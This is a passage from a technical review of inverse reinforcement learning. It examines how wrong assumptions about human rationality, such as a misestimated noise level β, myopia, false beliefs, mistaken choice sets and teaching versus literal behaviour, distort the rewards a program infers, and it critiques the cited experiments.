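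This happens because rational behaviour is often the same for many different rewards. On their grid, a person steps in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10, and two cells each give a reward between 0 and 4. Suppose the distant cell's reward is 4 and the nearer cell's is either 0 or 1. The rational person walks around the hole to the distant cell in both cases, so their path doesn't reveal whether the nearer cell's reward is 0 or 1. A person who plans 5 steps ahead goes to the nearer cell if its reward is 1 but not if it is 0, so their path distinguishes the two cases.

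Mutual information measures this difference. If θ stands for the true reward, the mutual information between the reward and the policy is

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

H(θ) is the uncertainty about the reward before any observation, and H(θ | policy) is the average uncertainty that remains once the policy is known. With 64 equally likely rewards, H(θ) is ln 64 = 4.16. The mutual information is then 0 if every reward leads to the same policy and 4.16 if every reward leads to a different one. Under a correct model, the remaining uncertainty equals the expected log loss, so the mutual information limits how much any inference method can improve on the prior.

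Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann behaviour can reveal as much as possible about a person's reward in cases where rational behaviour reveals nothing. Their proof uses a single choice between action A, which has a reward of θ, and action B, which has a reward of 0. θ can be any whole number from 1 up to some limit. A rational person always picks A. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how much A is worth to them.

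This proof assumes that the program has the exact choice probabilities and the value of β. Without β, choices can't determine the scale of θ. Even with β known, distinguishing θ = 10 from θ = 11 means telling apart error rates of about 45 and 17 in a million, which would take a very long record of choices. The theorem is correct, but a real program could learn less from ordinary mistakes than it suggests.

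The robot also can't always succeed by copying the rational person. In an example from Chan and colleagues, circumstances change so that A gives a reward of 0, while B has a 40% chance of giving θ and a 60% chance of giving −1. B's expected reward is then −0.2 if θ is 1 and +0.2 if θ is 2. The robot needs to know θ to choose correctly, but the rational person's earlier choices gave no information about it.

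*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* reaches a related conclusion about people who are still learning to act well. If the only assumption is that their losses from suboptimal choices become negligible on average, a program can generally identify their preferred action in each state and nothing more. To learn how they rank the other actions, it needs behaviour that reflects that ranking, as Boltzmann mistakes do. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar effect in one-off decisions between two options, where the person's preference is a trade-off between two kinds of error. The more uncertain the decision, the easier it is to identify the trade-off. For example, a cautious doctor and a bold one will do the same thing if a medical test is conclusive, but will act differently if the result is doubtful.

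Changes in behaviour can be informative too. Giles and Chan describe a person who prefers either apples or bananas and has two buttons, each of which gives either fruit with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to favour a button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know it tends to press a button again after it gives the fruit they like. In the grid experiment, the learner revealed more than a fixed Boltzmann person at β = 2, but less at β = 10.

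In Chan and colleagues' random processes, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the person revealed more about the reward than a rational person would, given enough data. Loss aversion may be the exception because a loss-averse person is fully rational about a distorted version of the reward. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Despite the name "illusion of control", a person with n = 0.1 underestimates their control, because values below 1 make all the possible outcomes seem almost equally likely.

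These rankings compare each bias, set to its most informative strength, with rationality, which has no strength to adjust. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The results show that bias can help inference, but not how often real people's biases would.

### The driving experiment

Chan and colleagues also tested myopia in a driving simulator. The driver wants to move into the right lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping close to a target speed. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first step of the plan and plans again. The program is always given the driver's planning horizon.

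One program used Bayesian inference to choose among four candidate rewards that differed only in the weight given to the target speed, which was 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. A second program used continuous inverse optimal control (CIOC), which searches for the single reward that best fits the driving. The log loss and information gained in the table come from the Bayesian program, and the other two columns come from CIOC.

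| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely rewards, a program that has learned nothing has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386, so the driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about its reward. That driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. Drivers with shorter horizons also merged when the weight was low, but they went off the road to overtake the car in front when the weight was high enough.

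The log losses are almost exactly what this one difference in behaviour would produce. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, the program can always narrow the candidates to two, for a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693. If only the highest weight leads to overtaking, the program identifies the weight with certainty a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has three candidates left and a log loss of ln 3 = 1.10, so its average log loss is 0.824. The experiment's result thus seems to depend on how many of the four speed weights make the simulated driver leave the road.

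The result confirms the theory but is weak evidence about traffic. At 0.1 seconds per step, even the longest horizon covers only 0.7 seconds, far less than an attentive driver would plan for. The candidate rewards differed in one number, and a different set of weights could have changed the table considerably. The CIOC results are also more favourable than they would be in a real application, because Chan and colleagues started the search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer. Even with that starting point, the reward inferred from the 7-step driver had a cosine similarity of only 0.350 to the true one.

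Chan and colleagues suggest that people might be trained to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot. The off-road overtaking shows how dangerous that could be in a real car. People would also have to adopt the intended bias precisely, since a program can extract the extra information only if its model of the bias is accurate. An approximate model often beats the Boltzmann assumption, but Chan and colleagues caution that it may not be enough to make a biased person more informative than a rational one.

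### Evidence since 2021

The 2021 simulations gave each person a single bias and always included the true reward among a few candidates. Hong and colleagues later retested myopia and false internal dynamics at several strengths and proved bounds on the reward error. Other researchers have studied biases outside the original eight.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated a driver who plans well, but only around the objects they notice, and who tends to overlook ice. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time and may hit a traffic cone or a parked car. The researchers recorded 100 trips and fitted a standard IRL model, which assumed that the driver had noticed everything. They gave the model the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and estimated the noise level, the discount factor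 and a possible bonus for driving on ice.

The fitted model still did not reproduce the driving. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, whereas the model crossed one and largely avoided the other. The model was also noisier and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to demonstrate that such failures are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are. But the result strengthens the case against treating bias as noise, because their IRL model failed despite having far more freedom than a Boltzmann model with β = 10. The true reward contains no bonus for driving on ice, so any bonus the model needed to fit the trips would be an error.

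Newer work also supports the idea that biased behaviour can be highly informative. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so it could learn how the two relate without an explicit rationality model. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to reach a target but circled a different position. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 93% of the distance to the target, against 96% for one trained on the true reward. Three methods that learn by imitating the demonstrator, including adversarial IRL, ended up no closer than they had started.

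Schwarzer and colleagues also compared random errors with systematic ones. The network could recover the target even when the arm always reached for the wrong place, as long as each target led to a different wrong place. It did substantially worse when random movements obscured the connection between the target and the reach. The mutual-information argument predicts this result, which held for continuous movements rather than a few states on a grid. The comparison with imitation is uneven, however, because the network had learned from 1,280 tasks with known rewards and a demonstrator whose habits never changed. For real people, such training data can come only from tasks where someone else has set the goal.

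## Does adjusting the noise level repair a wrong model, and which errors do least harm?

Tasks with an assigned goal also allow a much simpler repair, which is to keep Boltzmann rationality and use those tasks to estimate one number, β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this repair in 2022. Most earlier work had either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

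When the reward is known, β can be estimated separately from the reward's scale. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, a person who picks A 73% of the time has a β of 1. The program then uses that β to infer rewards it doesn't know.

This can help even when the person's mistakes are systematic. The person from the last section who plans 3 steps ahead always chooses a reward of 1 that is 2 steps away over a reward 6 steps away, however large. Suppose the researcher calibrates β on two tasks, one with a far reward of 4 and one with a far reward of 0.5. A Boltzmann-rational person would favour the far reward in the first task and slightly favour the near one in the second. The short-sighted person takes the near reward both times, which β = 0 explains best. The program therefore treats the person's next choice as random and leaves its belief in a far reward of 4 at 50%, as the correct model would.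 With β = 1, that belief fell to 9%.

However, a program with β = 0 learns nothing from any choice, including the choices this person makes well, which are those between two nearby rewards. A program that knows the person's planning horizon can still learn from those choices.

### Default, fitted and perfect models

The 2022 experiments used a 10 × 10 grid whose tiles had four colours. The program had to infer the reward for each colour from 1,000 candidates, all scaled to the same overall size. It received one of three kinds of feedback:

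- demonstrations, in which the person moves through the grid,
- comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two routes,
- emergency stops, in which the person sees the robot's planned route and chooses where to halt it.

The researchers fitted β separately for each kind, using four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each. The program then inferred a new reward from five more pieces. They compared this fitted program with a default program that used β = 1 and an oracle given the exact model of how the person chose. Their main measure was normalised regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward produces a policy as good as the true reward's, and 1 if the policy is no better than random.

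When the simulated person was Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and the fitted program did about as well as the oracle. The default program did much worse when the person's true β was well below 1. When the true β was above 1, the default had almost no effect on regret, but it increased the squared distance between the inferred and true rewards.

The researchers then gave the simulated people three of the biases from Chan and colleagues' work: myopia, optimism and caring mainly about the best moment (peak reward). Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and peak reward but made no difference for optimism. The table shows the results for a simulated person with both myopia and the peak-reward bias.

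| Program | Normalised regret |
|---|---|
| Default, β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| Oracle | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Fitting removed about four-fifths of the regret that a perfect model would have removed. The margins of error are wide, so the experiment doesn't show whether the perfect model was better than the fitted one. The benefit of fitting also depended on the kind of feedback. When the person was myopic, fitting helped substantially for comparisons but only slightly for emergency stops, where the difference was not significant.

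A user study with seven volunteers gave similar results. The volunteers saw the reward on the screen and steered a dot that moved six steps per second and kept going in its last direction if they pressed nothing. Each volunteer gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β beat the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no detectable difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which the volunteers answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

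The study shows that fitting β can help with real mistakes, but the researchers had deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. The baseline was also weak, since β = 1 has no special meaning unless the reward happens to have the right scale. Outside the laboratory, people pursuing their own goals may be more or less careful than volunteers pursuing a goal on a screen. The researchers acknowledge that giving someone a calibration reward may be difficult in practice, and suggest instead fitting β to ordinary behaviour by averaging over the rewards the person might have.

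### When fitting fails

To find out why fitting failed for some biases, the researchers compared each biased policy with the Boltzmann policies for many candidate rewards. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

With extreme optimism or pessimism, no candidate reward came close to reproducing the person's behaviour. The best β also varied more across rewards, so a value fitted to one task was less useful for the next.

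Extreme myopia, with a discount factor of 0.1, caused a different failure. The Boltzmann model could reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and the best β was nearly the same for every reward. But the fitted program did worse than the oracle because almost all the candidate rewards fitted equally well. A researcher who checked only the fit would have missed the problem, and the same can happen when the program assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

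### When a wrong β only changes the scale

As the first section explained, a wrong β by itself does little harm if the program can give the reward any scale.

The scale does matter to a robot that itself acts Boltzmann-rationally, since a larger reward makes it more decisive. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case. They score a policy by its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, and prove that for small enough mismatches, the loss is at most a constant times

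(β_true / β_assumed − 1)²

For example, suppose A is better than B by 1 and the program assumes β = 1. If the person's β is really 1.25, the program infers a difference of 1.25, and the robot picks A 78% of the time instead of 73%. By Villin and colleagues' score, the robot loses about 0.006. The loss is 0.021 if the person's β is 1.5 and 0.067 if it is 2. More demonstrations would not remove the loss, because they would only narrow the estimate around the wrong scale. A robot that always picks the best option would lose nothing.

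A wrong β is more harmful if part of the reward is already known, because the known rewards fix the scale and the error distorts the ranking instead. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is unknown. A person with β = 1 picks A over C 73% of the time, so C must also be worth 0. A program that assumes β = 2 infers 0.5 for C and ranks it above B, while one that assumes β = 0.5 infers −1 and ranks it below B. The program could avoid this error by estimating β from the person's choices between A and B, whose rewards are known. In the colour-grid experiments, the candidate rewards all had the same size, which also prevented a change of scale from absorbing the error.

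Combining different kinds of feedback causes a similar problem, because no single β can weigh them correctly when their noise levels differ. Suppose the rewards of X and Y differ by 1, and a program must infer which is higher. Three hurried demonstrations favour X and one careful comparison favours Y. If the program assumes β = 1 for all four, it calculates an 88% chance that X is better. If the true β is 0.1 for the demonstrations and 10 for the comparison, the correct probability is below 0.01%.

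β also affects which question a program should ask. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a reliable person, while comparisons were more informative from an erratic one, even when β was the same for both. A demonstrator can choose from many actions, most of which may reveal little, and an erratic one will often choose those. A comparison can limit the choice to two revealing options. This is a problem for the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the reward with comparisons, since an erratic person's demonstrations may not be worth collecting first.

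### Underestimating β is usually safer

In the two-option case, suppose the program initially assigns equal probability to "A is better by 1" and "B is better by 1". The person's true β is 1, so they pick the worse option 27% of the time. The table gives the program's average log loss after one choice.

| Assumed β | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
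| 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1.35 |

Assuming a β five times too high adds 0.77 to the loss, compared with 0.07 for one five times too low. At worst, a β that is too low leaves the program with its prior, whereas one that is too high makes it treat a mistake as strong evidence against the truth, which can increase the loss without limit.

The 2022 study proves more generally that, after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. It also found that, with a myopic person, lowering the default program's β to 0.5 made it perform more like the fitted program, while raising β to 5 made it perform worse.

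Another of the study's arguments for a low β is less convincing, because its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. According to the study, if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the program assumes. But suppose option A is really better than option B by 1, and β = 1. The true reward then gives a choice of A a probability of 73%, while a false reward that makes A better by 2 gives it 88% and so fits better. The program still ranks A first in this example, but it gets the size of the difference wrong.

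Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the advice with a newer method, which learns a distribution over action values and converts it into a distribution over rewards. They simulated demonstrators with four values of β, from almost random to optimal, and ran the method on each demonstrator under each assumed value. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With more data, assuming the correct β mattered more, but a slight underestimate still appeared safer than an overestimate.

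Bajgar and colleagues compared how much probability the program and the demonstrator gave to the best action. This tests imitation more than reward error, so it supports the advice only indirectly. Underestimating β also does harm when the scale of the reward matters. If a robot must weigh the inferred reward against a known cost, such as electricity, halving β doubles the inferred reward, and the robot will use up to twice as much electricity as the person thinks the result is worth.

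### A different β for each state

People are also more reliable in some situations than in others. A cook may be careful with a knife and erratic at the stove. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β depend on the state, so that the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(Σ_s β(s) r(s))

where the sum runs over the states on the path. Both β(s) and the reward r(s) are weighted sums of the state's features.

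When β varies by state, behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward in each state, just as it does with a single β. Lerner tries to separate them by assuming that several people share one reward and differ only in β. This helps only because β and the reward must both be weighted sums of known features. If β could be any function of the state, doubling a state's reward and halving everyone's β there would fit the data equally well.

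The formula also applies β at the state where a reward arises, which may not be the state where the person makes a mistake. If someone chooses badly at a junction with no reward, β(s) r(s) is 0 there whatever β is, so changing β at the junction doesn't affect the predicted path.

Lerner reports only one check, in which a program recovered the parameters of simulated agents built on the same formula. He planned to compare the model with ordinary Boltzmann rationality and the BPD on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but did not run the experiments. There is no evidence yet that a state-dependent β recovers real people's rewards any better.

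### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over all the options the person could have chosen, so the program also has to assume what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets may infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

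The effect of such an error depends on which options the robot adds or leaves out. Suppose a restaurant makes a curry mild, medium or hot, and a robot is equally unsure whether a customer prefers less spice or more, with each step in strength worth 1. The customer prefers less. The kitchen has run out of mild, so they choose medium over hot. With β = 1, the robot reaches these conclusions:

- If it knows that the choice was between medium and hot, it gives the correct preference a probability of 73%.
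- If it assumes that all three were available, it stays at 50%, because medium is the middle option under either preference.
- If it assumes that the choice was between mild and medium, it gives the correct preference only 27%.

After three such orders, the robot with the last assumption is 95% sure that the customer likes spicy food, because it assumes the customer turned down something milder when they actually turned down something hotter.

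Freedman and colleagues tested five classes of error in four grids containing a goal and lava, with 24 cases in each class. Median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually didn't change which route was best for the robot. But in one class, regret could be ten times as high as the maximum in the two most similar classes. In that class, the best option was available only in the robot's version, and each version also had options that the other lacked.

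The curry example falls into this class and suggests why it is so harmful. The person's choice can look like the worst available only if the robot's list adds something better and leaves out everything worse. If the person had the best option, they would choose it, and their choice would still look best to the robot. If the robot's list includes all of the person's options plus some extra ones, it still includes the worse options that the person rejected.

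Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average. This happens if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Every harmful error is then matched by an equally helpful one. But a robot that always assumes people notice every option makes errors in only one direction, so the theorem doesn't show that its errors cancel out.

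A small error of this kind can be serious. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end of a task. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It assumed the person had rejected this route, and the robot's regret was 0.666. It was less confident than a robot with the correct set of options, so a program's uncertainty isn't always a good measure of how wrong it is.

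Fitting β can limit the damage. If the robot calibrated β on a customer known to prefer mild food, and made the same mistake about the menu each time, the best β would be 0. The robot would then learn nothing from orders, which is better than learning the opposite of what a customer prefers. It would still need the correct menu to learn the actual preference.

### People who teach and people who don't

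Freedman and colleagues mention that researchers have also examined assumptions about how far a person acts as a teacher. A literal person does what they want, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will show the robot what they want.

Suppose there is an apple stall and a pear stall, and a person either wants only apples or likes both fruits equally. Someone who wants only apples goes to the apple stall, whether they are literal or pedagogic. A literal person who likes both picks a stall at random. A pedagogic person who likes both goes to the pear stall, because going to the apple stall could suggest that they want only apples.

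A robot that sees the person go to the apple stall gives "only apples" a probability of two-thirds if it assumes the person is literal, and a probability of 1 if it assumes they are teaching. The table gives the average log loss after one visit, with both preferences equally likely at the start.

| | Robot assumes a literal person | Robot assumes a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The person is literal | 0.48 | Infinite |
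| The person is teaching | 0.20 | 0 |

Treating a teacher as literal wastes some information, but treating a literal person as a teacher is worse because the robot may rule out the person's true preferences. This happens whenever a literal person who likes both fruits visits the apple stall, which is a quarter of all cases. If that person later visits the pear stall, the robot's model cannot explain both visits, because a teacher with a fixed preference would always visit the same stall.

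The infinite loss comes from assuming perfect teaching, and a robot that allowed for some noise would have a finite loss. As with errors in β, the robot does more harm by inferring too much from an action than by inferring too little. People who know that a robot is learning from them probably do some teaching, so the literal assumption may often be wrong, but it is the safer one in this example.

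### Keeping every reward that fits

If a program can't rely on any one rationality model, it can return a feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the behaviour. Researchers usually define this set under one model, such as optimal behaviour, so the program would have to combine the sets for several models to protect against a wrong one. Villin and colleagues mention work that uses uncertainty about the feasible set to decide what to explore next, and other work that looks for one reward that remains a good choice despite the ambiguity.

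In the myopia example from the first section, the immediate reward was 2, and the inferred later reward was 1.1 with a discount factor of 0.9 or 4 with a discount factor of 0.25. If any discount factor between these is plausible, the feasible set for the later reward runs from 1.1 to 4. Suppose a robot can deliver either reward immediately. Its choice depends on its decision rule, which the feasible set doesn't determine. If it wants the best guaranteed result, it should deliver the reward of 2. If it wants to minimise its greatest possible regret, it should deliver the other one, because it can then lose at most 0.9, compared with 2 if it delivers the first.

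Observing the person in different environments can make the set smaller. Villin and colleagues' program chooses the environment in which the next demonstration should reveal the most about the reward. In one experiment with 100 mazes, a version that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that cycled through the mazes did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the person couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a Boltzmann-rational person wanders at random, which shows that none of the reachable places is better than the others. A real person might give up or look for a way out, and the program would wrongly infer that they prefer certain places.

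A robot can also act cautiously on a distribution over rewards. On 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximised the average return over all plausible rewards with policies that maximised it over the worst 10%. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an optimal one. With samples from the exact posterior, caution raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1 and barely changed the true return, from 75.4 to 75.8. With their faster approximation, caution raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. Their method used the β that had generated the demonstrations, so the experiment tested caution about the reward only when the rationality model was correct.

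Allowing for more models of human behaviour makes the feasible set more likely to contain the true reward, but also makes the set less useful. If one of those models is a person who chooses at random, every reward is compatible with every record of behaviour, so the researcher still has to decide which models to rule out.

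## Do models of false beliefs and learned biases recover better rewards?

Researchers can narrow the possible models by recording people as they pursue goals that the program already knows. Because the goal is known, any consistent mistakes are evidence of how the person chooses. Researchers have used such tasks to estimate a single number, β, as described in the previous section. They have also used them to estimate what a person believes their actions will do, and to train a neural network to imitate a planning bias that nobody has specified in advance.

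False beliefs matter because an action that looks mistaken may be the best one given what the person expects. Suppose someone controls a robot arm with two buttons. The left button sends the arm to the right cup and the right button sends it to the left cup, but the person believes the opposite. The left cup is worth 1 more to them than the right cup, so with β = 1 they press the left button 73% of the time. A program that assumes they know the wiring wrongly infers that the right cup is worth 1 more to them.

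Fitting β doesn't repair this error. If a researcher asks the person to fetch the left cup, the person succeeds only 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. The best-fitting β is then 0, and the program learns nothing from later choices. A program whose model of the person includes the false belief recovers the preference exactly.

### Estimating beliefs from tasks with known goals

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) introduced a method that estimates a person's beliefs about how their actions affect the world, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards.

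Programs usually learn dynamics by recording what happens after each action. That would give the real dynamics here, and the program needs the outcomes that the person expected. Only the person's choices carry information about those, so Reddy and colleagues link choices to expectations through a "soft" version of the Bellman equation:

Q_i(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]

V_i(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_i(s, a))

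T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R_i is the known reward in task i. V_i is a smooth approximation to the maximum of Q_i over actions. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q_i), which is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. Each task has its own Q_i because the rewards differ, but all tasks share the same T.

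The method has three steps:

1. Record the person's actions in several tasks with known rewards.
2. Adjust T and every Q_i together to make those actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the soft Bellman equation differ.
3. Keep the estimated T and run ordinary IRL on new tasks, using T where IRL would normally use the real dynamics.

The penalty in the second step is essential because without it, the program could choose values of Q_i that fit the actions perfectly but have no connection to the rewards or the person's beliefs.

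Even with known rewards, many different beliefs may fit. If every recorded task has the same target, the program can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to that target. Reddy and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to record several tasks, because the same button in the same place can't lead straight to a target in the north and to another in the south. The second is an action-intent prior, which assumes that the person confuses the available actions with one another and doesn't imagine impossible outcomes:

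T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that someone who takes action a in state s wants the effect that action b actually has. For the person with the robot arm, f assigns probability 1 to the right button whenever they press the left one. The program then only has to learn which actions the person mixes up.

The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout the recording and that the person acts nearly optimally given those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume fixed beliefs for someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it unintuitive. They say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the correct beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

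### The grid experiment

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in a 7 × 7 grid. Any square could be the target, and the person could move in four directions. The researchers scrambled the person's beliefs about the controls, so that the person might think the "left" button moved them down. They then generated 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

The estimated beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The action-intent prior helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere in the grid, but only in some cases when the scrambling differed from square to square.

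The researchers then used the estimated beliefs in maximum causal entropy IRL to infer rewards from the behaviour of the person whose controls were scrambled in the same way everywhere. They measured error by return after re-optimising. Over ten random tasks, with ten runs of each, IRL learned useful rewards with the estimated beliefs but not when it assumed correct beliefs. Estimating the beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

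This is good evidence that false beliefs can badly distort inferred rewards and that known tasks can correct the errors, but weaker evidence that the inferred rewards were accurate throughout the grid. The true reward gave a large bonus at one target, so a robot could collect most of the return by finding the target, even if the inferred rewards of the other squares were wrong. Scrambled controls are also an extreme case of false belief, and ordinary IRL would probably do better with a person whose beliefs were only slightly wrong.

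In a second simulation, the person made a subtler error. They moved an object with arrow keys, believing that each key set its velocity and that inertia didn't exist. In fact the keys set its acceleration, so the person kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. Psychologists have found that real people also tend to underestimate inertia. The program correctly inferred both false beliefs from the person's failed attempts. When it used these beliefs to correct the key presses, the person tended to move the object straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues did not infer a reward in this simulation.

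### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether real people have false beliefs of this kind. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, in which each of nine possible landing sites was a separate task. After 9 to 18 practice games, each person played 45 games without help and 45 with it.

The program modeled a player's beliefs as a mixture of 100 random settings of the game's physics, each with seven parameters such as engine power and game speed. Game speed mattered much more than the other six. The players' actions best fit a game slower than the real one.

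To help a player, the program calculated where their action would take the spacecraft under the physics they seemed to believe in. It then took the action that would come closest to that result under the real physics. Neither step required the player's intended landing site as input.

With help, players landed successfully more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and the players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions, with ratings rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

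Some people played the assisted games first, so the program helped them using a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted games. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each player's own games and found that it matched the one the program had used. The players therefore seem to have shared an error, which would be useful to a designer who can't calibrate a machine for every user.

The study measured downstream performance without inferring a reward from the players, so it doesn't show that the grid result would hold for real people. Hong and colleagues later used the same game to study reward error directly.

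The study also leaves open whether the players really believed the game was slow. Someone who knows the true speed but reacts slowly might produce similar data. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The assistance could work equally well in all these cases. But a designer who wanted to fix the problem would need to know which one was true, because explaining the physics might correct a false belief but would not help with slow reactions. Comparing the assistance with a spacecraft slowed down for everyone would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from modelling beliefs.

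### Learning the bias with a neural network

Reddy and colleagues attribute every consistent mistake to false beliefs. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing any particular bias. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and finishes late. A program that assumes steep discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

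Their program learns a planner, which is a function that takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. Data alone can't determine the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that for any reward there is a planner that fits the behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return the recorded policy. Maximising a reward also produces the same behaviour as minimising its negative.

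Shah and colleagues therefore tried two additional assumptions. The first is that the rewards in some tasks are known, so the program can learn the planner from those tasks. The second is that people are close to optimal, and here the program is given no rewards. In that case, it starts with a planner trained to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and its estimates of the rewards together.

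The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network with an approximate Bellman update built into its structure. Once the network could turn rewards into policies, the program inferred the reward for a given policy by adjusting a candidate reward until the network's output matched that policy.

The tests used 12 simulated people and random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Six of the people acted consistently: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, one who overestimated how reliably their moves would succeed, and one who underestimated it. The other six used the same planning methods with Boltzmann noise added. The program received 8,000 policies. In tests that provided known rewards, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

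The table gives the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns average the results that Shah and colleagues report for individual people.

| Planner | Six consistent people | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
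| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network adjusted together with the rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Overall, learning the planner from known rewards worked better than either fixed assumption, but how much it helped depended on the bias. For the four hyperbolic discounters, the learned planner averaged 95%, compared with 76% for the Boltzmann assumption. For the four people with false beliefs about their movements, the learned planner averaged 85% and the Boltzmann assumption 80%.

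When people were consistent, learning their bias worked no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that a consistent person usually reaches the best square, even if by a strange route. A robot that knows this square can go there and stay, earning nearly the maximum reward even if the other inferred rewards are wrong. Modeling the bias more accurately therefore does little to raise the robot's score.

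The network also made its own planning errors. When the person was optimal, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

The table supports that conclusion only in part. With the six consistent people, the exact planner did better than the learned one, even though its assumption of optimality was wrong for five of them. With the noisy people, it did far worse because it couldn't account for random mistakes. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that included Boltzmann noise, but Shah and colleagues report no such test. Their results show that the networks of 2019 planned poorly, but don't rule out that learning a bias is worthwhile.

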